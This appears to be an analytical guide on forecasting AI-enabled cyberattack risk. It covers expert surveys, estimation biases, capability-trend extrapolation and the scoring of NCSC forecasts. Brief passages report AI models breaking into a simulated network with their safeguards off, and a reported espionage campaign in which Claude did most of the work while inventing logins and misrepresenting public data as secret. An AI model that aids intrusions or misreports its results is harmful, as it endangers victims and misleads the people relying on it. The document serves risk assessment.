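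Halstead and Righetti sort attackers into five classes according to the highest operational capacity level they can reach. For each class i, they multiply the probability that its members are capable of making a worm by the probability that at least one would be willing to release it. The product, pᵢ, is the chance of an attack from that class. The chance of at least one attack from any class is

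1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅).

Multiplying this by the damage from one worm gives the expected damage. The estimate covers only the first major attack, because that attack might lead either to better security or to imitators.

They then compared two states of the world. In the baseline, AI doesn't improve further. In the uplift state, a study at the end of 2025 finds that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to make an elite exploit within three months of full-time work. Anyone can download the models, which have no safeguards.

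Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The first wave, in July and August 2025, had 21 respondents, eight of them experts. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 17, four of them experts. Respondents in both waves estimated capability and willingness, and those in the first also estimated the total risk directly. Halstead and Righetti supplied the damage figure in the risk model themselves.

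In the risk model, the uplift state adds roughly $1–10 billion a year to the expected damage. In the direct estimates, the median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and the median expected damage from all worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The rough agreement between the two methods is somewhat reassuring, since they could have produced very different answers. But the same small group supplied most of the numbers for both, after reading the same 16-page briefing.

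There was broad agreement that making the exploit is much harder than the rest of the work. The biggest disagreement was about willingness:

| Attackers, by highest level they can reach | Halstead and Righetti | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, individual hobbyists | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| OC2, individual professionals | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| OC3, experienced teams | 4% | 60% | 90% |
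| OC4, capable states | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| OC5, the most capable states | 3% | 35% | 5% |

If OC3 groups were certain to be capable, these figures would put the yearly chance of a worm from them between 4% and 90%. Halstead and Righetti give a low figure because criminal groups have avoided worms that cause indiscriminate damage, since these attract the police. One Ukrainian group infected about 10 million machines with the Conficker worm, then found that the resulting network had drawn too much attention to use. The argument for a higher figure is that OC3 includes hundreds of groups, some of them terrorists, and only one would have to be willing.

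The study can't show which argument the respondents found convincing. They never discussed their answers, as they would have in IDEA, and a discussion might have revealed whether they really disagreed or had read the question differently. Halstead and Righetti withheld their own estimates to avoid influencing anyone, and now think sharing them would have been better. They would also prefer a separate estimate of the number of attackers, since the chance that at least one is willing depends heavily on how many there are.

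Even with an exploit, hobbyists and individual professionals have only about a 0.1–10% chance of managing the remaining work, according to the estimates. Even North Korea's hackers made several mistakes in WannaCry, including a kill switch that stopped it after seven hours. If AI helped only with exploits, many amateurs would still fail. But Halstead and Righetti think an AI that can write exploits could probably write the rest of a worm too, because both depend on general coding ability. If so, the same improvement in AI would raise both the chance of getting an exploit and the chance of completing the rest, and an analyst who changed only one would underestimate the uplift.

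The risk model leaves out that defenders could use the same AI to find and fix flaws. The respondents did consider two policies: keeping the models closed with safeguards, and giving defenders a four-month head start. The median expert and the median superforecaster expected both policies to reduce the risk compared with unrestricted release, but individuals disagreed a lot about how much.

The survey also asked when the uplift state would arrive. The median expert said 2031 and the median superforecaster 2029. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos model proved far better at writing exploits than earlier models, and Halstead and Righetti now think both dates are too late. They don't consider the uplift state to have arrived, because at the time of writing nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that a downloadable model of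 the same ability would meet their definition. The damage estimates depend on the capability and not on those dates, but they assume the defences of 2026.

### The survey of 272 experts

The highest published figures come from a much larger survey with much broader questions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk. The Delphi survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one.

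For every risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for a world with pragmatic, cost-effective measures. For 18 of the 24 risks, the average probability of catastrophe under business as usual was at least 10%. These were among the highest:

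| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

"Catastrophic" here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's page about the study, gives the 10% figure in its first takeaway and the definition only further down. Someone who reads only the takeaway may think the figure refers to mass deaths, when many of the experts were thinking of financial losses.

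The financial threshold is low for a worldwide total over five years. In a pilot, the researchers found that some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year, so they raised the threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion. If cybercrime costs $300 billion a year, which is within the usual range of estimates, attacks involving AI would count as catastrophic if they caused just 7% of the five-year total. The researchers also didn't ask for a baseline, so it is unclear how much of that damage would have happened without AI.

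Raising the threshold left a gap, because the next level down, "severe", still ended at $10 billion. An expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had no correct level to choose and may have picked "catastrophic".

The answer format may also have raised the figures. Someone who had no idea and divided the points equally among the categories would give catastrophe 20%, close to the highest average in the survey. The experts clearly didn't all do this, since their averages differ between risks, but people often spread their answers across the categories they are shown. Using the mean also gives a few very worried experts a lot of influence, as in the example of the six hospital managers.

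Saeri and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They add that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Forecasting tournaments used a far stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, and put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01–0.35%. Because the definitions differ, the gap between the two sets of figures shows little about which is more accurate.

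Combining the 18 figures with the formula for at least one success would be a particular mistake, because the formula assumes independent risks. If each risk had a 10% chance, it would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. These risks aren't independent, and some are partly the same event. For example, an AI-designed biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The researchers didn't ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn against inferring it.

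The survey is weak evidence for any particular probability. It is better evidence that experts on AI risk are worried and expect ordinary precautions to help. The order of the five most severe risks is also uncertain, because their average scores were all between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale.

### Two opposite errors

People tend to find a detailed story more likely than a vague one, although added detail can only make it less likely. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In 1982, they asked 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the chance of events in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States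 would then suspend relations. The typical estimate was 0.14% for a suspension and 0.47% for an invasion followed by a suspension, although the second outcome includes the first.

The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by giving it a cause. Threat scenarios are written to make attacks easier to imagine in the same way. Someone who has just read a vivid account of a gang that phishes a nurse, moves through the network and locks the admissions database will probably overestimate the chance of that exact attack.

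Writing several scenarios doesn't necessarily improve the estimates. Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes exercises in which experts worked through many possible futures for countries such as Canada. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The most open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were the most affected, because they could see how almost every scenario might happen. A quick check is therefore to make sure that the probabilities of mutually exclusive scenarios add up to no more than 100%.

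Breaking an attack into steps counters this error, since multiplying the probabilities shows how much each added detail lowers the overall chance. But it can also produce the opposite error, an estimate that is too low. Suppose an attack has 12 steps and a capable gang has a 95% chance of completing each, which gives it a 54% chance overall. Experts rarely like to call anything nearly certain, so they might put each step at 80%. Over 12 steps, that seemingly slight caution lowers the overall estimate to 7%.

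Experts may also underestimate the overall chance of success if they forget that a gang which has passed six steps is probably a good one, or that it can try another route when a step fails. Murray and colleagues note a similar problem in formal arguments that an AI system is safe. To be 95% confident in a conclusion that needs ten independent claims to be true, someone must be about 99.5% confident in each claim.

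Hedging can also make the total too high, because it pulls estimates towards the middle and so raises them when the true probabilities are small. If each of four steps had a 5% chance and experts said 10%, the total would be 16 times too high. The estimates for the hospital's four steps are all between 10% and 30%, so cautious experts could easily have set them too high. The total is most likely to be too low when the chain is long and its steps are easy.

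The best protection is to estimate the total both ways, as Halstead and Righetti did. They add that simple models often forecast as well as complicated ones when data are scarce, which is another reason not to split an attack into 12 steps when four will do. For the hospital, the analyst could ask a separate group for the chance of any such closure in 2026, before showing them the chain or a story about it. Suppose they say 60%, while the steps and the allowance for other routes give 31%. The analyst would do better to ask the group how they expect the closures to happen than to average the two figures, which would hide the problem. If they name a route that the analyst left out, the model needs changing. If they only describe the phishing attack again in more detail, the 60% is probably too high.

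## Carrying a likelihood from 2026 to 2030

The 26% chance of a hospital closure in 2026 came from 0.30 expected closures that year, counting only attacks that begin with a phished login. An analyst who reuses 26% for 2030 assumes that four years of better AI, better defences and changes among the gangs will cancel out. To do better, the analyst has to decide what will change and how fast, and whether the estimate is for 2030 alone or for the whole period up to then.

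### "In 2030" and "by 2030"

At a constant 0.30 closures a year, the chance of at least one closure in 2030 is 26%, the same as in any other year. Over the five years from 2026 to 2030, the expected number is 5 × 0.30 = 1.5, and the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−1.5) ≈ 78%.

The two calculations use the same gangs and hospitals and differ only in the length of the period. On the UK yardstick, the same threat is "unlikely" over one year and "likely" (59%) over three. A minister who reads "unlikely" in one document and "likely" in another could easily think the threat has grown.

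Now suppose the rate does grow, by half each year:

| Year | Expected closures | Chance in that year | Chance from 2026 to the end of that year | The same at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.30 | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 2027 | 0.45 | 36% | 53% | 45% |
| 2028 | 0.68 | 49% | 76% | 59% |
| 2029 | 1.01 | 64% | 91% | 70% |
| 2030 | 1.52 | 78% | 98% | 78% |

The two 78% figures in the last row have different meanings. One is the chance of a closure during 2030 if the rate grows, and the other is the chance of a closure at any time in the five years if it doesn't.

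Uncertainty about the rate also matters more over a longer period. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.45, which still averages 0.30. The chance for 2026 hardly changes, at 25%, but the five-year chance at a constant rate drops from 78% to 71%. It drops because a rate of 0.15 would be low in all five years, a possibility the simple formula leaves out.

### Weighting two states of AI

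The growing rate belongs to the assumed state for 2030, in which criminals' agents carry out the whole intrusion. Growth of half each year multiplies the rate by about five over four years, so the analyst should check that changes in the individual steps could produce such an increase. Here is one invented set that does:

| | 2026 | 2030 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 200 | 300 | Attacks are cheaper, but gangs still need people to negotiate |
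| Initial access | 0.10 | 0.15 | Agents tailor the deception to each employee |
| Spread inside the network | 0.30 | 0.45 | Agents find their way around unfamiliar networks better |
| Deployment without being stopped | 0.25 | 0.50 | Agents lock the systems before staff can react |
| Disruption lasting 24 hours | 0.20 | 0.15 | More hospitals keep a backup copy offline |
| **Expected closures** | **0.30** | **1.52** | |

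Better backups hinder the gangs, so the other changes have to multiply the rate almost sevenfold. Such growth can't continue indefinitely, because the chance of deployment would reach 100% if it doubled again by 2034.

Nobody can be sure that criminals will be using such agents in 2030. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they will, and a 40% chance that the gangs will still be about as effective as in 2026. The likelihood for 2030 is then

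0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 26% ≈ 57%.

The result depends heavily on the 60%:

| Chance that the stronger capability is in use | Likelihood of a closure in 2030 | UK yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | No term |
| 40% | 47% | Realistic possibility |
| 60% | 57% | Likely |
| 80% | 68% | Likely |
| 90% | 73% | Likely |

Each 10-point increase in the capability forecast raises the likelihood by about 5 points. The analyst should therefore publish the 60% forecast and the likelihoods with the capability (78%) and without it (26%) beside the overall 57%, which is a weighted average of the two cases and doesn't describe either one.

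Averaging the expected closures instead of the chances gives too high a figure, because many of the extra closures in the stronger state would happen in a year that already had one. That average is 0.6 × 1.52 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 1.03, which would convert to a 64% chance.

The 26% for the weaker state is probably too high as well, since hospitals may improve their backups whatever happens to AI. With the last step at 0.15, the weaker state has a 20% chance of a closure, and the overall likelihood falls to 55%.

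"In use" also combines two forecasts. The 60% might come from an 80% chance that the agents exist early enough and a 75% chance that, if they do, gangs are using them. Evidence about AI progress mainly affects the 80%.

### Forecasts that depend on AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks the same panel for forecasts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters. In total, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both the first survey, in mid-2025, and the eighth, in spring 2026.

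The ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results. One question concerned a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answers were:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
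| Rapid: AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are far below those of Saeri and colleagues, who counted much smaller harms as catastrophic.

The figures are cumulative. Under rapid progress, the rise from 1% to 10% works out at a yearly chance of about 0.2% until 2050 and 0.1% afterwards, so the danger doesn't increase each year. Under slow progress, the yearly chance is about 0.02% until 2030, 0.05% from then until 2050, and 0.02% after that.

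Conditional forecasts reveal disagreements that a single figure hides. Suppose two experts both put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 3%. The first thinks rapid AI progress has a 50% chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% with rapid progress and 1% without it. The second thinks rapid progress has only a 10% chance, but puts the risk at 21% with it and 1% without it. If AI then advances rapidly, the first expert should move to 5% and the second to 21%.

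Combining the panel's figures like those for the hospital may be misleading. A reader who gave rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress 80% would get about 0.26% by 2030, but this leaves out the panel's "moderate" scenario. A weighted average of two medians also isn't necessarily what the median expert would say overall.

The panel's own forecasts of AI progress don't supply the weights either. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) quotes the question, which asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. Someone certain that progress would fall midway between two scenarios might answer 50% for each without believing that either had a 50% chance of coming true. The critique also argues that even the "slow" scenario describes something close to AGI. If so, the 0.08% isn't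 a forecast for a world in which AI stalls.

The difference between the two rows reflects more than AI progress, because a world with rapid progress would probably differ in other ways too. For example, the panel's median forecast of cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2026 was $25 billion under slow progress and $31 billion under rapid progress, even though nearly half the year had passed and the scenarios describe 2030. Some of the gap may reflect what the scenarios imply about AI's current pace, and some may come from experts exaggerating the contrast between two vivid scenarios.

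Conditions are more useful if someone can observe whether they have been met. In a pilot with the same institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters what would follow from several hypothetical results of AI evaluations. For the hospital, the condition could be that a downloadable model completes a named test intrusion in at least half of its runs. Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditions that a decision-maker controls, because no one can tell from a 20% chance alone whether acting would change it. A health ministry could ask for the likelihood with and without a rule requiring offline backups.

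### How far to extend the capability trend

The length of task that AI can complete is the best-measured trend available, but sources disagree on how fast it is growing. The table uses four sources. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a study by Lyptus Research. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives AISI's estimates for hacking tasks and a calculation from METR's software data. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the new doubling time.

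| Measurement | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks since 2019 (The Decoder) | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold | 30-fold |
| Hacking tasks, estimate of November 2025 (AISI) | 8 months | 2.8-fold | 64-fold |
| Hacking tasks since 2024 (The Decoder) | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold | 340-fold |
| Hacking tasks, estimate of February 2026 (AISI) | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold | 1,200-fold |
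| Software tasks since late 2024 (AISI, from METR's data) | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold | 2,800-fold |
| Software tasks, November 2026 (Faisal) | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 10,000-fold |

The fastest trend gives about four times as much growth as the slowest over one year, and more than 300 times as much over four years. AISI warns that its fitted curve is "not a future prediction", and two models released after its February estimate were well above the curve.

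The hospital estimate, though, only requires a judgement on whether agents will be able to do the whole intrusion by 2030, not a figure for that year. According to Faisal, the newest models complete software tasks that take a person about a working week. If an intrusion is comparable to a four-week task, the length of task AI can complete has to double twice more, which would take seven months at the fastest rate and 20 at the slowest. At either rate, agents would be capable of the intrusion well before 2030, and further growth would add little to the likelihood because their ability would no longer be the obstacle.

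The conclusion is less certain if AI does worse in real work than in tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimated benchmark performance with data from inside two AI companies. The tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability were 33 times as long on the benchmark as in OpenAI's own work, and 41 times as long as in Google's. Closing a 33-fold gap would take about five more doublings of task length. If the same gap applied to hacking, agents would be ready in about two years at the fastest rate but not until 2032 at the slowest. Naam also found that task lengths in OpenAI's work grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

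Naam's comparison is about research, which may be a poor guide to break-ins. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff didn't find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, even as models kept improving at tasks with a checkable result. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics. Most of an intrusion is checkable in this sense, because an attacker can see whether a password works. Choosing a victim and negotiating a ransom depend more on judgement, and people do both in the assumed state for 2030.

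Errors in the measurements matter less than the gap between tests and real work. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would shift the date by four months at the fastest rate and a year at the slowest.

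A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A trend measured over the easier stretch could therefore overstate how fast AI will progress later. Tests also have too few long tasks to measure further progress well. AISI's suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the newest models completed nearly all of them.

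Recent forecasts have mostly been too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that AI would complete 24-hour software tasks with a 50% success rate by the end of 2026. Within weeks, a new model had an estimated task length of about 12 hours, and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert surveyed between 20 April and 11 May predicted 3.4 hours at 80% reliability by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

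The newest result is directly relevant to the hospital scenario. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards against cyber misuse switched off, both models broke into it without human help in every completed run. An analyst who had given an 80% chance that capable enough agents would exist in time might now raise that to 95%. If the chance that gangs use them stays at 75%, the combined figure rises from 60% to 71%, and the likelihood of a closure in 2030 rises from 57% to 63%.

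A reasonable rule is to extend a capability trend only as far forward as its measurements go back. The faster rates mostly date from 2024, so in 2026 they support a projection to about 2028, which is also where the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) stops. After that, it is safer to assign probabilities to several possible states than to extend a curve.

### Adoption, defences and intent

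The delay before criminals can get a new capability is much shorter than four years. AISI found that the best open-weight (downloadable) model of June 2026 was four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays that small, open-weight models could match the Zero Energy result during 2027.

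Gangs then have to build the model into their operations. Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, expects that in 18 to 36 months, roughly between late 2027 and mid-2029, criminal services will package AI agents for multi-step attacks. Before that, Koch expects most criminals to use AI to speed up familiar methods and only some to exploit the most advanced capabilities early. The forecast gives no probabilities, but it suggests that 2030 allows enough time for adoption and 2027 may not.

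Defences improve only as fast as budgets and staffing allow, and Koch notes that smaller firms often have nobody watching their networks around the clock. But some improvements are abrupt. A rule requiring offline backups could lower the last probability in the chain within a year or two, so the analyst should check which changes are already planned instead of extrapolating from past improvements.

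Attackers' intent has no trend worth extending to 2030. More gangs may attack hospitals if attacks become easier, or a police crackdown may drive them towards other victims. The analyst can keep the number of willing groups near its present level, then recalculate the likelihood with half and twice as many.

Forecasts of harm rise much more slowly than AI capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to grow from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $70 billion in 2031 under rapid AI progress, or $46 billion under slow progress. The higher figure implies growth of about 22% a year, less than the 27% a year between 2022 and 2025. Total cybercrime losses are only a loose guide to hospital closures, but they suggest that growth of 50% a year is steep. At 22%, the hospital scenario would have 0.67 expected closures in 2030 and a 49% chance of at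 least one, compared with 78% at 50% growth.

### Checking the estimates against each other

Experts who answer questions about several dates and events often contradict themselves without noticing. The chance of a closure by the end of 2030 can't be lower than the chance by the end of 2028, because any closure by 2028 has also happened by 2030. It also can't be lower than the chance in any single year of the period. The chance for a single year can fall from one year to the next, for example if most hospitals move their backups offline in 2029.

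A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. The 78% for 2030 covers only attacks that begin with phishing. If two in five closures come from other routes by then, the chance of a closure by any route is 92%. An expert who accepts the 78% can't consistently put the chance by any route at 70%. The panel's medians are consistent in this way. Under rapid progress, the median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is 10% from AI and 15% from any cause.

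The overall estimate also has to lie between the conditional estimates. If the likelihood is 26% in one state and 78% in the other, and the two states cover every possibility, the overall estimate cannot be 85%.

Analysts should check what each percentage is conditional on before comparing dates. The median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Experts also gave a 50% chance that the event would happen by 2035, but only on the assumption that it happens at all. If "at all" means by 2050, the chance of the event by 2035 is about 31%.

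Likelihood ranges should be wider for later dates. The plausible range of 10–45% for 2026 corresponds to 0.11 to 0.60 expected closures. If the rate could grow by anything from nothing to a doubling each year, the range for 2030 is 0.11 to 9.6 expected closures, or from a 10% chance to near certainty. The top of that range combines the highest starting rate with the fastest growth, so the analyst may reasonably narrow it. But an analyst who gave a range of 50–65% for 2030 would be claiming to know more about that year than about 2026.

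This check works best on the expected number of closures, because percentages bunch together near 100%. A range of 90–99% corresponds to anything from 2.3 to 4.6 expected closures, and a ministry planning spare ambulances would need to know where in that range the number falls.

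## Checking past assessments against events

Some forecasts about AI and cyberattacks are already old enough to compare with events. The NCSC published assessments of the subject in January 2024, May 2025 and autumn 2026, looking ahead to about 2025, 2027 and 2028 respectively. The agency uses the terms of the UK yardstick, so most of its judgements come with a probability range.

### The NCSC's forecasts since 2024

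The first four judgements below come from the January 2024 assessment and from the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025. The last two come from the NCSC's annual review of November 2026. That review and the NCSC's latest AI assessment both look ahead to 2028.

| Published | Judgement | Band | Horizon | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
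| January 2024 | AI will increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks | Almost certain | January 2026 | The most serious UK incidents increased, but AI's share is unknown |
| January 2024 | Attackers will achieve more advanced uses of AI | Unlikely | Before 2025 | Probably didn't happen, though "advanced" has no definition |
| May 2025 | Someone will develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely | "To 2027" | Open; AI agents have broken into a simulated network unaided |
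| May 2025 | AI will increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods, not by creating new ones | Highly likely | "To 2027" | Open; the methods are still familiar, but the increase is unclear |
| November 2026 | Attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical UK infrastructure | Highly likely | By 2028 | Open |
| November 2026 | China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations | Highly likely | By 2028 | Open; much of the evidence will be secret |

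The forecast about advanced uses has the clearest deadline. The NCSC gave advanced malware as an example of what the most capable states might produce. In May 2025, it wrote that attackers were almost certainly already using AI for several purposes, including "basic malware generation". The word "basic" suggests that the agency knew of nothing more advanced, so the forecast probably held. But this evidence comes from the agency that made the forecast, and a state that had built advanced malware with AI in 2024 would have hidden it.

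The forecast about volume and impact is harder to judge. In the year to August 2025, the NCSC's incident team supported victims in 429 incidents, of which 48% were nationally significant, according to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog. Another law firm, Slaughter and May, reports that "highly significant" attacks, a more serious category, rose by 50% on the year before. The rise and its timing fit the forecast. But in the next year, the number of incidents that needed support fell by 21% to 337, and the number that were nationally significant fell by more than 60% to 80, according to Constantin (2026) in *NCSC annual review*.

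A change in how the agency classifies incidents could explain some of the drop, and most of that year fell after the forecast period. The counts also measure impact poorly, because a single attack can do great damage. Jaguar Land Rover, for example, reported about £196 million in direct costs from an attack in 2025.

The January 2024 assessment had named increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks as the sign that attackers were using AI effectively. By that test, attackers became less effective at using AI in 2026, which hardly anyone believes. The counts evidently depend on a lot besides AI, so they can't confirm or refute the forecast. In December 2024, the NCSC described criminals as using AI to "increase the volume and heighten the impact" of attacks. This nearly repeats the wording of the forecast, but it doesn't confirm the forecast because it isn't a measurement.

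The May 2025 judgement about existing methods makes two claims. The first, about the methods themselves, has held up well. Constantin reports that most successful attacks in the latest year used known flaws, stolen logins or deception, and that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways. The second, that volume and impact will increase, has no clear support yet. If the increase never comes, the agency could call the judgement half right, but under the usual rule it would be false, because a statement that joins two claims with "and" is true only if both are.

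The forecast about AI-powered malware has a different problem, which is that it may already have come true. Criminals have been writing malware with the help of chatbots for some time. If that counts as "AI-powered", a single ransomware attack with such malware on a power company or hospital would fulfil the forecast. If the malware has to consult an AI model while it runs, such an attack is much rarer. The NCSC gave a broader claim a lower probability band. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the agency thinks attackers will "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. The two judgements are compatible, since one attack is easier to achieve than many.

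Anyone who scores these forecasts in 2028 should use the original wording rather than the headlines. The NCSC called AI-powered attacks on UK critical infrastructure within two years "highly likely", which means about 80–90%. The headline of *Cyber chief*, the agency's own announcement, describes the UK as "facing" such attacks within two years, without giving a probability. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) presents the forecast as a certainty in its headline and as "likely" in the summary beneath it.

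### Whether fully automated attacks have arrived

In May 2025, the NCSC thought advanced attacks would still need skilled people. It expected these people to keep experimenting with automating parts of the work, such as finding flaws and altering malware to avoid detection.

Six months later, Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign in which attackers let Claude run large parts of the operation. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude also invented some logins and presented public information as secret, so the attackers couldn't simply trust its results.

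The campaign is consistent with the forecast because people still made the main decisions. But the attackers had automated most of the attack chain, which would have surprised anyone who read the NCSC assessment as predicting that AI would help with only a few separate tasks.

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 supports the forecast more directly. TechInformed quotes its finding that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported". In research settings, AI agents had run irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done and failed to recover from simple errors, though they were much better at single steps. TechInformed also reports that in the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, AI systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and fixed 43.

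Those limits didn't last long. Later in 2026, two OpenAI models broke into AISI's well-defended simulated network without help, and an agent in AISI's July test unsuccessfully attacked a real open-source project.

The NCSC's forecast can be read in two ways, because "the development of" an attack is ambiguous. If it means building a system that can carry out an attack, the simulated break-ins arguably count, and an event that the agency called "unlikely" has happened. If it means attacking a real victim, the forecast still stands, because people made decisions in the espionage campaign and the attempt in the AISI incident failed. The second reading is more natural, because the next sentence of the assessment is about what attackers will need to do. Even on that reading, the forecast looks much less likely to hold than it did in May 2025.

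The horizon is open in either case. "To 2027" could end on the last day of 2026 or the last day of 2027. The word "advanced" leaves room for argument too, since someone could dismiss almost any automated attack as too simple to count. A checkable version might read:

> Before 1 January 2028, an AI system breaks into an organisation with a staffed security team and steals or locks its data, with no human decision between the choice of target and the theft or locking, according to a published investigation.

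This version leaves out attacks that stay secret, so its probability should be lower than that of the event itself.

### Scoring a forecast

Once the wording is clear, an analyst can calculate the forecast's Brier score, for which lower is better. Here are the two possible scores for a forecast of 30%, the middle of the yardstick's "unlikely":

- The event happens: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49
- The event doesn't happen: (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09

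Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so the 30% forecast scores better only if the attack doesn't happen.

A score of 0.49 doesn't show that 30% was the wrong forecast, because events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten. But the outcome does favor forecasts that gave the event a higher probability. If a rival agency had said 80%, it would have rated the event 2.7 times as likely as the first agency did. A reader who had trusted both agencies equally should now be about 73% confident that the rival had the better estimate, which is far from enough to refute the first agency's forecast.

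A larger set of forecasts is more informative. If ten independent events each have a 30% chance, an analyst should expect three to happen, and six or more would happen only about 5% of the time. The NCSC's first two assessments contain just one "unlikely" judgement each, which is too few to test the agency's use of the term this way.

Five of the six key judgements in the May 2025 assessment contain "almost certainly". Forecasts this confident should be easier to discredit, because an event with a 97% chance should fail to happen only about once in 33 times. But several of them could hardly fail. One is that AI will almost certainly continue to make "elements" of intrusions more effective and efficient, which even a slightly better phishing email would satisfy.

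An easy forecast can also score well without showing any skill. The NCSC gave a "remote chance" to universal access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. Almost no technology reaches everyone within two years, so a person who knew nothing about AI could have made the same forecast and been nearly sure of being right.

Vague wording hides errors because people can choose its meaning after the event. Suppose an agency makes ten forecasts and calls each one nearly certain. Four are clear enough to check, and one of those four is wrong. The other six would fit any outcome. The agency can report nine successes out of ten, but it was right on only three of the four forecasts that could have failed.

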